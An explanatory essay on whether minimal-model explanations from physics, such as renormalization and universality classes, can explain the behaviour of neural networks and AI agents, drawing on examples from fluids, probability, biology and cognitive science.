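# Whether minimal-model explanations apply to neural networks and AI agents

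## What is a minimal-model explanation?

A minimal-model explanation accounts for a pattern shared by very different systems by showing that most of their differences do not affect the pattern. The idea comes from physics, where a highly simplified model of a magnet or a fluid can predict some of its features as well as a detailed model would, and physicists can often show mathematically why. Philosophers of science later treated this as a distinct kind of explanation. It appeals to people who study neural networks, the trained computer programs behind current artificial intelligence. Networks that differ in size and design often behave in similar ways, and nobody can follow what each of their billions of numbers does. Whether minimal-model explanations apply to neural networks is an open question, and it is hard to answer without a fairly exact understanding of how such explanations work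 in physics.

### A fluid of arrows

Water and gasoline have little in common as chemicals. Water consists of small molecules that cling to one another, gasoline of a mixture of long and short hydrocarbons. But let either of them run slowly between two flat walls a distance h apart, and at a distance y from one wall its speed settles at

v(y) = G · y · (h − y) / (2μ)

where G is the pressure drop per unit of length and μ is the viscosity, the liquid's resistance to flow. The graph of speed against position is a parabola, zero at the walls and highest in the middle. All the chemistry enters through μ, which changes the height of the parabola and leaves its shape alone.

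In principle, a physicist could derive a parabola by following every molecule of the water, then do the same for the gasoline. Both calculations would be correct, but their agreement would look like a coincidence.

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), the philosophers Batterman and Rice approach the puzzle through a third fluid, a lattice gas that exists only in a computer. It consists of point particles on a hexagonal lattice, a flat grid in which every site has six neighbours. The particles have no chemistry, and each moves in one of six directions, advancing one site per time step. When particles meet and their momenta cancel, as when two collide head-on, their directions turn by 60 degrees. Otherwise they pass through each other. The individual particles look nothing like a liquid, but their average velocity over large blocks of sites and many time steps follows the same parabola between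 two walls as water's does.

*Lattice gas automaton modelling of a vortex flow meter* (2017) simulates a channel 120 blocks long and 48 blocks wide, with 16 by 16 sites in each block, and averages the velocity over a long stretch of the channel and 100 time steps. The velocity profile was parabolic when the program fed particles in at one end and removed them at the other, but almost flat when a simulated fan drove the flow. So the parabolic velocity profile depends on how the flow is driven, even if the choice of fluid hardly affects it.

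Whether the model behaves like a fluid also depends on the lattice. Boghosian, in *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata*, recounts that an earlier model from the 1970s used a square grid with four directions. It conserved particles and momentum just as well, but it failed as a fluid because the drag on an obstacle depended on the obstacle's orientation relative to the grid. In 1986 two groups found that using six directions eliminates this dependence. The viscosity term in the averaged equations contains an array of numbers with four indices, which inherits the symmetries of the lattice. In two dimensions, any such array that is unchanged by a 60-degree rotation is unchanged by every rotation, which may not be true of an array that is unchanged by a 90-degree rotation. The model also needs a seemingly optional collision in which three particles meet symmetrically. Without it, the model conserves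 an extra quantity that no real fluid conserves.

The six-direction model still has one flaw. Its lattice singles out a state of rest, which real fluids don't have, and this puts an unwanted factor in front of one term of the flow equation. Rescaling the velocity removes this factor if the fluid has constant density. A simplified model can therefore be very wrong about molecules, but it still has to be right about a few other things, and it isn't obvious beforehand which ones.

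### Averaging, rescaling, repeating

Physicists used the term "minimal model" before philosophers did. In *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Goldenfeld (2023) describes minimal models as those that "most economically caricature the essential physics". Goldenfeld argues that making such a model more realistic would complicate the mathematics without changing the leading behaviour, because the model represents a whole class of models that includes the realistic version. People often mistake a minimal model for a poor approximation that more realism would improve, according to Goldenfeld.

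His main example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals. In 1957 Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer replaced the complicated attraction between electrons in a metal with a single number, V. Their theory gives an energy gap, roughly the energy needed to break up a pair of electrons, that depends on V through the factor exp(−1/(N·V)), where N counts the electron states available. Later theorists put back the vibrations of the crystal and the repulsion between electrons. Their formula has more constants and better predicts the transition temperature of a particular metal, but it keeps the exponential form and reduces to the original when the coupling is weak. The simple model explains why there is a superconducting state and what mathematical form it takes, but predicting the temperature at which lead becomes superconducting requires the details it leaves out.

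The procedure that sorts models into classes is the renormalization group. It repeatedly averages out small-scale detail and rescales, to find which details survive. In steps:

1. Imagine a space in which every point is a possible system. For magnets, the coordinates of a point might say how strongly each atom pulls on its neighbours, its next neighbours, and so on.
2. Average. Group neighbouring parts into blocks and replace each block by one variable that summarises it.
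3. Rescale, so that the blocks take the place of the original parts. The outcome is again a system of the same kind, which is to say another point in the space.
4. Repeat. The system travels through the space, and some differences between systems shrink on the way while others grow.
5. Look for the points that the procedure leaves where they are. These are the fixed points. All the systems that travel to the same fixed point make up a universality class, and they share their large-scale behaviour.

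The best-known successes concern critical exponents. As a magnet warms towards the temperature T_c at which it loses its magnetism, its magnetization falls to zero in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, where β is a critical exponent. According to Boghosian, the exponents should depend only on the system's symmetries and number of dimensions. In the Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours, β is 1/8 in two dimensions and about 0.33 in three. If the arrows can point in any direction in space, the three-dimensional value is about 0.36. Real magnets are far more complicated than either model, but the extra detail shouldn't change the exponents.

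The Ising model is also used to model alloys, liquids turning into vapour and, as Goldenfeld points out, cells in the retina and the yearly harvest of pistachio trees. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who did not think deriving the model from atomic theory would be a great success: "for which physical system would one be 'deriving' it?"

### An example that fits on a page

The calculation for magnets is long, but *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) studies a case that has the same ingredients and needs only school algebra. The "systems" in this case are probability distributions. Each round takes two independent draws from a distribution, adds them (the averaging step), and divides the sum by √2 (the rescaling step). The next round starts from the distribution of the result. After ten rounds, each value combines 2^10 = 1,024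 of the original draws.

We can track the distribution's shape through its cumulants, a list of numbers that starts with the mean and the variance. The third cumulant measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. (Formally, the n-th cumulant is the n-th derivative, at t = 0, of the logarithm of the average of e^(tx).) Cumulants of independent variables add, so summing two draws doubles every cumulant. The n-th cumulant scales with the n-th power of the variable, so dividing the sum by √2 divides its n-th cumulant by 2^(n/2). Each round therefore multiplies the n-th cumulant by 2^(1−n/2). *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (Ashworth, Liò and Caso, 2025) uses this rule to study small networks.

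Now take two unrelated distributions. One is a fair coin flip, scored as +1 or −1. The other is the waiting time for a random event such as a radioactive decay, measured in units of its mean and shifted to have mean zero.

| Cumulant | Factor per round | Factor after ten rounds | Coin, before and after | Waiting time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (variance) | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
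| Third | 0.707 | 1/32 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0.063 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1/1024 | −2 and −0.002 | 6 and 0.006 |

The higher cumulants shrink even faster. A distribution whose cumulants are zero from the third onwards is a Gaussian, or bell curve, and the procedure leaves it unchanged. So the Gaussian is a fixed point, and the distributions for the coin and the waiting time both converge to it. This is the renormalization version of the central limit theorem, the result that sums of many independent quantities follow a bell curve.

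The example gives the word "irrelevant" an exact meaning. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) calls the higher cumulants irrelevant because they shrink under the iteration. The coin has two outcomes and the waiting time has a continuum of them, but this large difference shrinks away at a known rate. Each round multiplies the variance by exactly 1, so it stays the same, and strictly speaking there is a separate Gaussian fixed point for every variance. Each round multiplies the mean by √2, so any nonzero mean grows, and one has to subtract it at the start.

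The choice of √2 matters too. Dividing by a larger number makes the variance shrink toward zero, so the distribution collapses to a spike, while dividing by a smaller number makes the distribution spread without limit.

Some distributions never converge to a Gaussian. The Cauchy distribution has a bell-like shape, but its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The sum of two Cauchy draws is exactly twice as wide as one draw. Dividing by √2 leaves it wider by a factor of √2, so after ten rounds it is 32 times as wide and no closer to a Gaussian. Calvo and colleagues prove more generally that distributions with tails of this kind do not converge under the √2 scaling. With another scaling (for the Cauchy, dividing by 2), they can converge to other fixed points. Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, derives the same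 family, the Lévy stable distributions, in a less rigorous but more transparent way. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* notes that all stable distributions except the Gaussian have infinite variance.

So the calculation also shows where the boundary of the Gaussian's class lies. Independence is one of the conditions for membership, since cumulants need not add when the draws influence each other. Even when the conditions are known, it can be hard to tell whether a particular case meets them. For example, a Cauchy distribution with its tails cut off very far out has a finite variance and will eventually reach the Gaussian, but for many rounds it will look like a case that never does.

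### Three questions and a second case

One natural view, the common-features account, is that a model explains because it shares the relevant features of its target, though it may distort the rest. In both the lattice gas and water, for example, particles affect only their near neighbours, collisions conserve the number of particles and their momentum, and no direction is special on average.

Batterman and Rice think a list of the features that different systems share is not enough to explain the pattern those systems have in common. The list doesn't explain why these features are necessary for the pattern, why all the other details are irrelevant to it, or why such different systems share the features at all. In their view, the explanatory power lies in the answers to these questions.

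The second question matters most. Renormalization shows that the other details stop affecting the system's large-scale behavior, and the same calculation identifies the features that determine that behavior. In the cumulant example, finite variance is necessary because sums of Cauchy variables, which lack it, approach a different distribution, while the higher cumulants are irrelevant because they shrink. The third question has a partial answer that doesn't come from the calculation. Any quantity with an upper and a lower limit has a finite variance, and this includes many of the things people weigh and count.

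This account fits fluids less neatly. Boghosian describes the aim of lattice gases in terms of renormalization, as the search for invented small-scale rules whose coarse-grained behaviour falls in the same universality class as the real phenomenon. But he derives the flow equations from the kinetic theory of gases, assuming that particles about to collide are uncorrelated, which he calls unlikely to be true at high density. His derivation shows that the averaged equations have the right form, but not that water and the lattice gas flow to a common fixed point, as one can show for the coin and the waiting time.

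The second case in Batterman and Rice comes from biology and is less closely related to renormalization. In very many species, about half of the offspring are male, although the species differ in almost everything else, including how they mate and how they determine sex. The biologist Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have exactly as many children in total as the females. If there are fewer males than females, the average male therefore has more children than the average female. Parents who tend to produce sons then get more grandchildren, so the tendency spreads and the proportion of males rises. The same holds with the sexes swapped, so only an even split is stable.

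The argument becomes more interesting when sons and daughters differ in cost. Let a son cost C_M and a daughter C_F, in food or effort, and let parents have a fixed budget. The expected number of grandchildren through one son is proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of males, and through one daughter to 1/F, where F is the number of females. Neither sex is the better investment when the return per unit of cost is equal, that is, when C_M · M = C_F · F. The male share of the population is then

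M/(M + F) = C_F/(C_M + C_F)

Suppose that a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter. The formula then gives a male share of one third. To see why, consider parents who can raise either 6 sons or 12 daughters. In a population with equal numbers of each sex, a son and a daughter produce the same number of grandchildren on average, so selection favours parents who have daughters. Once there are two females for every male, each son produces twice as many grandchildren as a daughter, so 6 sons produce as many as 12 daughters and selection favours neither. If sons and daughters take equal resources, the formula gives one half.

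The formula includes nothing about genes, courtship or anatomy. It applies only if a son and a daughter each take a fixed amount of resources to raise, however many the parents have, and if sons compete for mates across the whole population rather than mainly with their brothers.

This looks like the same kind of explanation as the one for fluids. A simple model covers a huge range of species, and we can explain why the differences between them don't matter. But the explanation doesn't use renormalization, which would mean grouping animals into blocks, rescaling the population and following it to a fixed point. Instead, the stable ratio is an equilibrium of natural selection, and the other details don't matter because every offspring has one father and one mother regardless. This may mean that universality classes are only one way to show that details are irrelevant, or that Batterman and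 Rice's account extends the physics too far. Other philosophers' objections to the account depend partly on this issue.

### Networks as the thing that needs explaining

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, sums the results, adds a number called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Its architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and how the units connect.

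Training sets a network's parameters. It starts from random values and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's average prediction error on a set of examples. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, so it usually determines the starting values and the order of the examples. A language model is a network trained to predict text, typically the next word or fragment of a word. An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model that can use tools, for instance to browse the web or run programs.

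Networks can enter a scientific explanation in two easily confused ways, and Ashworth and colleagues use both in one paper. They train very small networks to carry out the renormalization step from the example above, which takes two numbers and returns their sum divided by √2. A single layer with both weights equal to 1/√2 and no nonlinear function does this perfectly. Here the network is a model of something else, as a weather simulation is a model of the weather, and we judge it by how well it matches.

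They then ask why some networks cannot learn the step. Their example has two units in the middle layer, weights constrained to treat the two inputs alike, and the nonlinear function z + αz², with α ≠ 0. Matching the cumulants gives several conditions on the weights. One requires the two first-layer weights to have a nonzero sum, and another requires the sum to be zero. No weights can satisfy both, so any solution that training finds is a poor approximation. Here the network is what needs explaining, and the explanation is a short piece of algebra about it.

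Minimal-model explanations of networks belong with the second use. The counterparts of water and gasoline might be two networks with the same architecture and different random seeds, which after training differ in nearly every parameter but reach almost the same loss. They might also be two language models from different companies, or two agents that take the same action for the same apparent reason. The counterpart of the lattice gas would be something much simpler than any of them, such as a small network or a formula with a few constants.

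Researchers often study simple stand-ins of this sort, called toy models. It is useful to know that a toy model behaves like a large network, but this corresponds only to seeing the parabola appear on the screen. To establish that the toy is a minimal model, someone has to show that what it leaves out is irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and say how far the irrelevance extends. Theorists have something close to this for one case, the Gaussian limits of very wide networks. Elsewhere even the first step of the procedure is unclear. In a lattice gas, neighbouring sites are the obvious ones to average together, but a language model's parameters have no comparable arrangement that shows which ones to group.

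## Does such an explanation need a universality class?

Few people who study neural networks can say which universality class a network belongs to, or whether it belongs to one. If minimal-model explanations require a universality class, most attempts to explain networks this way fail. Batterman and Rice make the class central, although their own biological example, Fisher's account of the sex ratio, does not rest on a renormalization calculation. Other philosophers have since debated what the class contributes and whether something simpler could replace it.

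### Does the lattice gas explain water?

Explanations usually have a direction. If a flagpole has height H and the sun is at an angle a above the horizon, the pole's shadow has length H/tan(a). We can use this formula to calculate either length from the other, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the other way round.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that Batterman and Rice's account doesn't give explanation a direction. Water and the lattice gas belong to the same universality class. If their shared membership lets the lattice gas explain the behaviour of water, it should equally let water explain the behaviour of the lattice gas, but scientists don't explain a simple model by citing a complicated real liquid.

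McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that neither the lattice gas nor the real fluid explains the other. The pattern to be explained is that water, gasoline and the lattice gas all flow with the same profile. The explanation is the demonstration that the differences between them have no effect on that profile. The lattice gas is another instance of the pattern, and a striking one because it looks so unlike a liquid that its success prompts people to ask for an explanation.

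This answers the objection but limits what a minimal model can explain on its own. On McKenna's reading, running the lattice gas on a computer doesn't explain anything about the water in a particular pipe without the demonstration and some reason to think that the demonstration covers that water. Similarly, even a complete explanation of why many language models share some ability wouldn't explain why one of them gave a particular wrong answer.

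Lange also argues that membership of a class is itself a common feature, since all the systems in the class travel to the same fixed point. Batterman and Rice would then seem to hold a more abstract common-features account. McKenna is willing to call sharing a fixed point a common feature. But Batterman and Rice's complaint was that common-features accounts give the same answer, "accuracy about the relevant features", whether the question is how accurate a model has to be in order to explain or what makes it explanatory. The shared fixed point might be what makes the model explanatory, but it doesn't determine which parts of the model have to be accurate.

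That makes the two accounts distinct, though perhaps not by much. Whichever is right, judging a proposed explanation of neural networks requires knowing which features matter and how we know that the others don't.

Lange's remaining objection is that an explanation need not answer every question it raises. A symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry. McKenna thinks that Batterman and Rice's questions need answers before there can be an explanation. Until someone shows that the omitted details are irrelevant, the agreement between the lattice gas and water could be a mathematical coincidence, and nobody would know how far to trust it. One could still use the model to predict the fluid's behavior, but not to explain it.

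McKenna's reply seems right about the question of why the remaining details are irrelevant, but it is less convincing about the question of why such different systems share the relevant features. An engineer who knows that chemistry affects the flow only through viscosity can explain why different fluids have the same flow profile without knowing why molecules conserve momentum.

### Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls

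Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, goes further and argues that the renormalization group cannot by itself answer Batterman and Rice's three questions. The renormalization group shows that certain details are irrelevant, but Batterman and Rice asked why they are irrelevant. Povich illustrates the difference with the cerebellum, a part of the brain that has more neurons than the cerebral cortex and yet appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, since knowing that it is irrelevant doesn't explain why.

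The distinction is good, but it is harder to apply to renormalization than to the cerebellum, and Povich concedes that it is blurry for the lattice gas. In the cumulant example, the calculation shows why the higher cumulants shrink. An experimenter who deletes part of a system and sees no change doesn't learn from that why the part made no difference. Much of the evidence about neural networks is of this weaker kind.

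Povich's argument is stronger on why different systems share the features that matter. Liquid crystals flow differently from water because their molecules, which are often rod-shaped, give the liquid a preferred direction, so the equations need extra terms. We can learn that a liquid crystal has a preferred direction and water doesn't only by studying the two liquids. Likewise, we can't learn from a general calculation that raising a son takes the same parental resources as raising a daughter in sheep but not in bees.

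Povich then argues that we can do without these answers. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical, and we don't need a theory of colour to know that their colour makes no difference. There may be no interesting reason why apples and bowling balls are both round. Requiring one would also start a regress, since whatever explained the roundness would need explaining too.

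The example can be made more exact. Suppose that a ball of mass m and radius r rolls without slipping down a slope of angle θ. Gravity pulls it along the slope with a force m·g·sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall. Friction holds it back and makes it spin. The friction force works out as k·m·a, where a is the ball's acceleration and k is a number that depends on how far from the centre the mass lies. It is 2/5 for a uniform solid ball and 2/3 for a thin hollow one. The net force equals mass times acceleration, so

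m·g·sin θ − k·m·a = m·a, which gives a = g·sin θ/(1 + k)

The mass and radius both cancel. On a slope of 10 degrees one metre long, every solid ball takes about 1.28 seconds and every thin hollow ball about 1.40 seconds. The derivation shows that size and mass are irrelevant, why they are irrelevant, and where the result stops holding (for instance, when the slope is so steep that the ball slips). It uses no averaging, rescaling or fixed point.

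So a universality class is not the only way to show that details are irrelevant. Povich goes further, concluding that minimal models explain because they accurately represent what the pattern depends on. Like the philosopher James Woodward, he holds that an explanation must show what would have happened if the relevant factors had been different, as the formula does for a steeper slope or a hollow ball. On this view, the renormalization group is an important method for discovering the relevant factors, but not a separate kind of explanation.

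Michael Strevens and Michael Weisberg hold a related view. Strevens starts with a detailed causal account of an event and removes whatever isn't needed to produce the event, which leaves the factors that made the difference. Weisberg describes a kind of modelling that keeps only the core causal factors. On this view, showing that a factor is irrelevant is a step towards finding the factors that make a difference, whereas Batterman and Rice think that showing irrelevance is itself what explains.

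The two sides may disagree partly because they are trying to explain different things. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, separates two questions about critical exponents. The first is why a particular system has its exponents. For example, a fluid near its critical point has the same β as the three-dimensional Ising model because both are three-dimensional and a single number describes each one's transition. This answer takes the universality class for granted.

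The other question is why an unlimited range of systems must share these exponents at all, and renormalization answers it. Common features answer the question about the single fluid well, but Batterman and Rice are more interested in the question about the class. According to Rodriguez, renormalization is unusual because it calculates the exponents from one crude model and, in the process, justifies starting from such a crude model.

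Rodriguez also points out that "universality" has a technical sense, tied to renormalization, and a loose one. In the loose sense, pendulums are universal, since a pendulum of length l has a small-swing period of 2π√(l/g) whatever it is made of. Batterman accepts such cases, but the notion is then too broad to capture what physicists found new about renormalization. It seems best to keep "universality class" for the technical sense and to allow that pendulums, rolling balls and perhaps neural networks can have minimal-model explanations without belonging to one.

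### Oil droplets that solve mazes

The dispute is harder when the pattern is something like perception or memory. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, consider oil droplets that move by themselves. Chemists put an oil containing a reactive ingredient into a strongly alkaline solution. The reaction at the droplet's surface makes the surface tension uneven, which causes the liquid inside to circulate. This circulation brings more of the ingredient to the surface, and the droplet moves. It can follow an acidity gradient, and will find the shortest path through a maze if the experimenter puts an attractant at the exit.

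Bacteria also follow chemical gradients. A bacterium uses an estimated 8,000 receptors to compare a chemical's current concentration with its recent concentration, and switches between swimming and tumbling accordingly. Some researchers have therefore suggested that the droplets, which have only a few ingredients, could serve as minimal models of cognition.

The philosopher Patrick McGivern saw a dilemma in this. On Batterman and Rice's account, a minimal model explains its target because both belong to the same class. So either the droplets are themselves cognitive, or they are not valuable minimal models of cognition.

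Brancazio and Meyer avoid the dilemma by denying that cognitive behaviours form a universality class. They adopt a working definition from research on simple organisms, in which cognition couples sensing to movement in a way that serves the system's existential needs. A bacterium swims up a gradient to find food, but the droplet follows the gradient because of a chemical reaction that, they argue, contributes to its upkeep only by accident, if at all.

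They make the same point about memory. Slime moulds leave trails of slime and avoid crossing them, which saves them from searching the same ground twice. When no unexplored ground is left, they stop avoiding the trails. Droplets also leave chemical trails that affect where they go next, but they don't adjust their response in this way. Although the two behaviours look alike, only slime moulds count as cognitive under the definition.

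Researchers disagree about whether the droplets are agents. Matthew Egbert, who models them on a computer, notes that the reaction drives a droplet towards conditions that speed up the reaction, and suggests that droplets may be minimal examples of agents that act to satisfy their own needs. Brancazio and Meyer answer that the reaction takes place at the surface and does not serve the droplet as a whole.

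Brancazio and Meyer's argument depends heavily on their definition of cognition, which they offer as workable, not final. If a behaviour is cognitive only because of what it does for the system, two systems can move in exactly the same way and still differ in cognition, so no procedure that keeps only the movement could pick out the cognitive ones. But this counts only against a single universality class for all of cognition. They allow that droplets might be minimal models of gradient-following, and that there may be other useful ways of grouping cognitive systems.

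Similarly, it would be surprising if everything people call reasoning or planning in AI agents had one minimal model. A narrower pattern, such as how often agents fail as a task gets longer, doesn't face the same objection, because researchers can measure it without deciding whether the agents are cognitive or have needs.

### Beer's agents

Brancazio and Meyer still think that simple models can explain something about cognition, and their best examples are neural networks. In the 1990s the cognitive scientist Randall Beer began building small simulated agents to test claims about what minds require. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that cognitive science should concentrate on "representation-hungry" problems, which seem to require a system to have an internal stand-in for the things it deals with.

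Beer's agent lived in a two-dimensional world. It had an eye made of distance sensors, two motors, an arm and a hand, and a small network controlled it. Networks of the kind Beer used typically follow an equation of this form for each unit i:

τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the unit's current state and τᵢ sets how slowly it changes. The sum adds the signals from the other units, each passed through an S-shaped function σ with a bias θ and then multiplied by a weight w. Iᵢ is the input from the sensors. The states change continuously, so the agent's response to an object depends on what has happened to it recently as well as on what it senses now.

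Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to find the weights. It starts with many random settings, scores each one on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. The resulting agents could find their way around objects, tell circles from squares, judge which gaps they would fit through, and build simple structures. According to Brancazio and Meyer, the agents did this without internal representations.

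These agents can be used to explain behaviour in two ways. They show that a behaviour doesn't require something people assumed it did. They also allow a dynamical explanation, which treats the agent and its surroundings as one system moving through a space of possible states. The explanation describes which paths through this space are possible and what pushes the system onto one instead of another. It doesn't depend on what the parts are made of.

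Beer has applied the same approach to gliders in the Game of Life, a program in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid. He disturbed two identical gliders in different ways, which left them in different states, and then gave both the same further disturbance. One survived and the other fell apart, because the effect of the second disturbance depended on the state each glider was already in. Beer doesn't claim that gliders are alive or think.

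Critics such as Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that a model of this sort explains only if its parts correspond to the mechanism in the real system. Brancazio and Meyer reject that as a general rule, but leave open whether some phenomena Beer studies might need a mechanistic explanation.

Beer's agents are good evidence about what is possible. One agent that sorts shapes without representations is enough to refute the claim that sorting shapes always requires them. It doesn't follow that representations are irrelevant in an animal that has them. Similarly, if a toy network performs a task without some component, a large network may still use that component for the task, and may even need it.

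### Neurons, feedback and market crashes

Brancazio and Meyer allow that Batterman and Rice's account may work well for some of neuroscience. They cite 2015 work by Lauren Ross that discusses canonical models, which are simple equations that stand in for a whole family of detailed neuron models.

Many neurons are silent until the electric current entering them exceeds a threshold I_c, and then fire repeatedly, very slowly at first. Just above the threshold, the neuron spends most of each cycle creeping past the voltage at which it used to rest. If v is the distance from that voltage, then v changes at a rate of roughly

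dv/dt = A·(I − I_c) + B·v²

where A and B are constants. The time to get past the slow stretch is π/√(A·B·(I − I_c)). Close to the threshold this is much longer than the rest of the cycle, so the firing rate is proportional to √(I − I_c). Making the excess current four times as large doubles the firing rate.

The neuron's ion channels, the gates that let charge in and out, affect only A and B, so they can differ greatly between neurons without changing the square root. Further terms in the equation matter less and less as the current approaches the threshold. The result doesn't cover neurons that lose their resting state in another way. In some of these, the firing rate jumps straight from zero to a definite value.

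The philosopher Wei Fang has extended the idea to design principles in biology, meaning arrangements that recur in many organisms and machines. Integral feedback is a simple example. Suppose a system should keep some output y at a target y₀, and it contains a quantity z that changes at the rate y − y₀ and in turn affects the output. If the system settles down, z has stopped changing, so y must equal y₀. This holds however the rest of the system works, although the rest determines whether and how quickly the system settles down. Biologists have found this arrangement in bacteria, whose receptors return to their usual activity when the level of a chemical stays constant.

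Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2018) argue in *Market crashes as critical phenomena?* that a model of stock-market crashes has many of the features of a minimal-model explanation. The comparison with physics is looser here. Placing crashes in a universality class would require showing that the differences between traders and markets disappear under averaging, as the differences between molecules do. Nobody can collect thousands of crashes under controlled conditions, and a formula that fits the few available crashes could do so for many reasons.

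The neuron and feedback cases are stronger because short calculations show that once we know a few quantities, we can predict the outcome just as well without the remaining details. The calculations otherwise have little in common, since one is for behaviour close to a threshold and the other is for a system that has settled down.

### Irrelevance without a fixed point

Philosophers have a name for this relation. A quantity T screens off a detail D from an outcome Y when

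P(Y | T, D) = P(Y | T)

The left side is the probability of the outcome given both T and the detail D, and the right side is its probability given T alone. The equation means that once we know T, learning D doesn't change what we should expect. Wesley Salmon based an account of explanation on this kind of statistical relevance, and Tim Räz has since applied that account to deep neural networks.

For a rolling ball, Y could be the time it takes to reach the bottom. T consists of the length and angle of the slope and the number k, and D is the ball's size, mass or colour. For the slow flow between two walls, T includes the viscosity, and D is everything else about the liquid's chemistry. T may depend on details, as viscosity depends on a liquid's molecules.

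The equation is easy to satisfy in uninteresting ways. If T lists a network's outputs for every possible input, it screens off the network's weights from its behaviour, but it merely restates that behaviour. T is useful only if it is much simpler than the system and we can find its value without first observing the outcome.

The data may also contain too little variation. Imagine a shop in which all the small balls are solid and all the large ones hollow. The large balls take longer to roll down a ramp, so size predicts the time. Once we know whether a ball is hollow, knowing its size can't improve the prediction, because no two balls in the shop differ much in size without also differing in k. The shop's records would look the same even if size itself slowed a ball down. To find out whether it does, someone has to make a large solid ball and roll it.

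This suggests a stricter, interventionist version of the criterion: changing D while holding T fixed leaves Y unchanged. In symbols,

P(Y | do(T), do(D)) = P(Y | do(T))

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the quantity instead of merely observing it. It fits well with Woodward's idea that explanations tell us what would happen if things were different.

The two versions can disagree about neural networks. Suppose that laboratories use two optimizers, the rules that turn errors into changes in a network's weights, and that everyone who uses the second also takes smaller training steps. In the published results, the choice of optimizer might make no difference to the loss among networks of the same size trained on the same amount of data. But training fails if someone switches to the second optimizer without reducing the step size, so the optimizer was irrelevant in those results only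 because people had compensated for it.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to the stricter test because a researcher can copy a network exactly, change one thing and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain or a city. But holding T fixed can be difficult, since changing the weights may also change T. The equality will also rarely be exact, so anyone who claims a detail is irrelevant should say how large a difference they would ignore.

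Screening off gives us less than renormalization does. An experiment establishes that details are irrelevant only for the systems and changes that somebody tried, whereas the cumulant calculation establishes this for every distribution that meets certain conditions and gives the rate at which the differences disappear. Without such a calculation, we need more experiments to find out how far the irrelevance extends, and we may have no good way to guess where it will fail.

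### Linking a model to its target

A result about a model can be correct and still give us no understanding of the model's target if we lack scientific evidence connecting the two. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty" in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*.

Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which places two types of actor on a grid with some empty squares. Each actor wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own type. An actor with eight neighbours is therefore content if three are like itself, but moves to the nearest empty square if only two are. After enough moves the board is segregated, although every actor would have accepted being in a minority. The result does not depend on whether one runs the model with coins on a chessboard or on a computer, or on the exact order in which the actors move.

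This shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. Explaining why actual cities are segregated also requires evidence that people's preferences drive where they move, and that something else, such as discrimination by institutions, isn't responsible. Sullivan reports that such evidence came only many years later and was limited. The order of moves doesn't matter in the model, but that doesn't help show what causes segregation in actual cities.

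Sullivan argues that the same holds when the model is a neural network. She compares three networks that are about equally hard to look inside:

| What the network predicts | What connects it to the target |
|---|---|
| Whether a mole is cancerous, from a photograph | Extensive medical knowledge that links a mole's appearance to cancer |
| Future illnesses, from medical records | Partial knowledge; the network seems to rely partly on which tests doctors chose to order |
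| Sexual orientation, from photographs on dating sites | Very little; many of the cues are grooming and photographic conventions |

The network for faces was very accurate. Its creators took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both facial features and sexual orientation, but if the network relied on grooming habits, its accuracy is no evidence about hormones. Sullivan concludes that the lack of evidence linking the network to the phenomenon limits our understanding more than the difficulty of seeing inside the network does.

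In Sullivan's examples, the network is a model of something else. When we want to explain the network itself, the link is from a toy network or a formula to a large network, and it needs evidence that the large network does the same thing for the same reason. Similar curves are weak evidence, since many processes can produce them. Sullivan notes that explanations of mathematical dependences may need a different kind of link. A theorem about all networks of a certain kind needs no experiment to confirm it, but someone still has to check that the network in question is of that kind.

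### A working test

These arguments suggest a test that doesn't depend on a universality class. None of the philosophers above proposes it in this form, and it is meant for sorting cases, not as a definition of explanation. A minimal-model explanation should meet four conditions:

1. **A pattern across different systems.** Several systems that differ in substantial ways behave alike in some respect that people can measure.
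2. **A demonstration of irrelevance.** A calculation or experiment shows that the differences between them don't affect the pattern. Renormalization can provide this, and so can a simple derivation or an experiment that changes the details while holding the relevant quantities fixed.
3. **A stated boundary.** The explanation says under what conditions the details stop being irrelevant.
4. **Evidence that the target lies inside the boundary.** Somebody has checked that the conditions hold, at least approximately, for the system they want to explain.

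A solid ball on a gentle slope meets all four. Schelling's model has a real pattern to explain, but for a long time there was little evidence that it applied to actual cities. The oil droplets fail the demonstration of irrelevance as models of cognition, because the difference between a droplet and a bacterium is what matters on Brancazio and Meyer's definition. They might do better as models of gradient-following.

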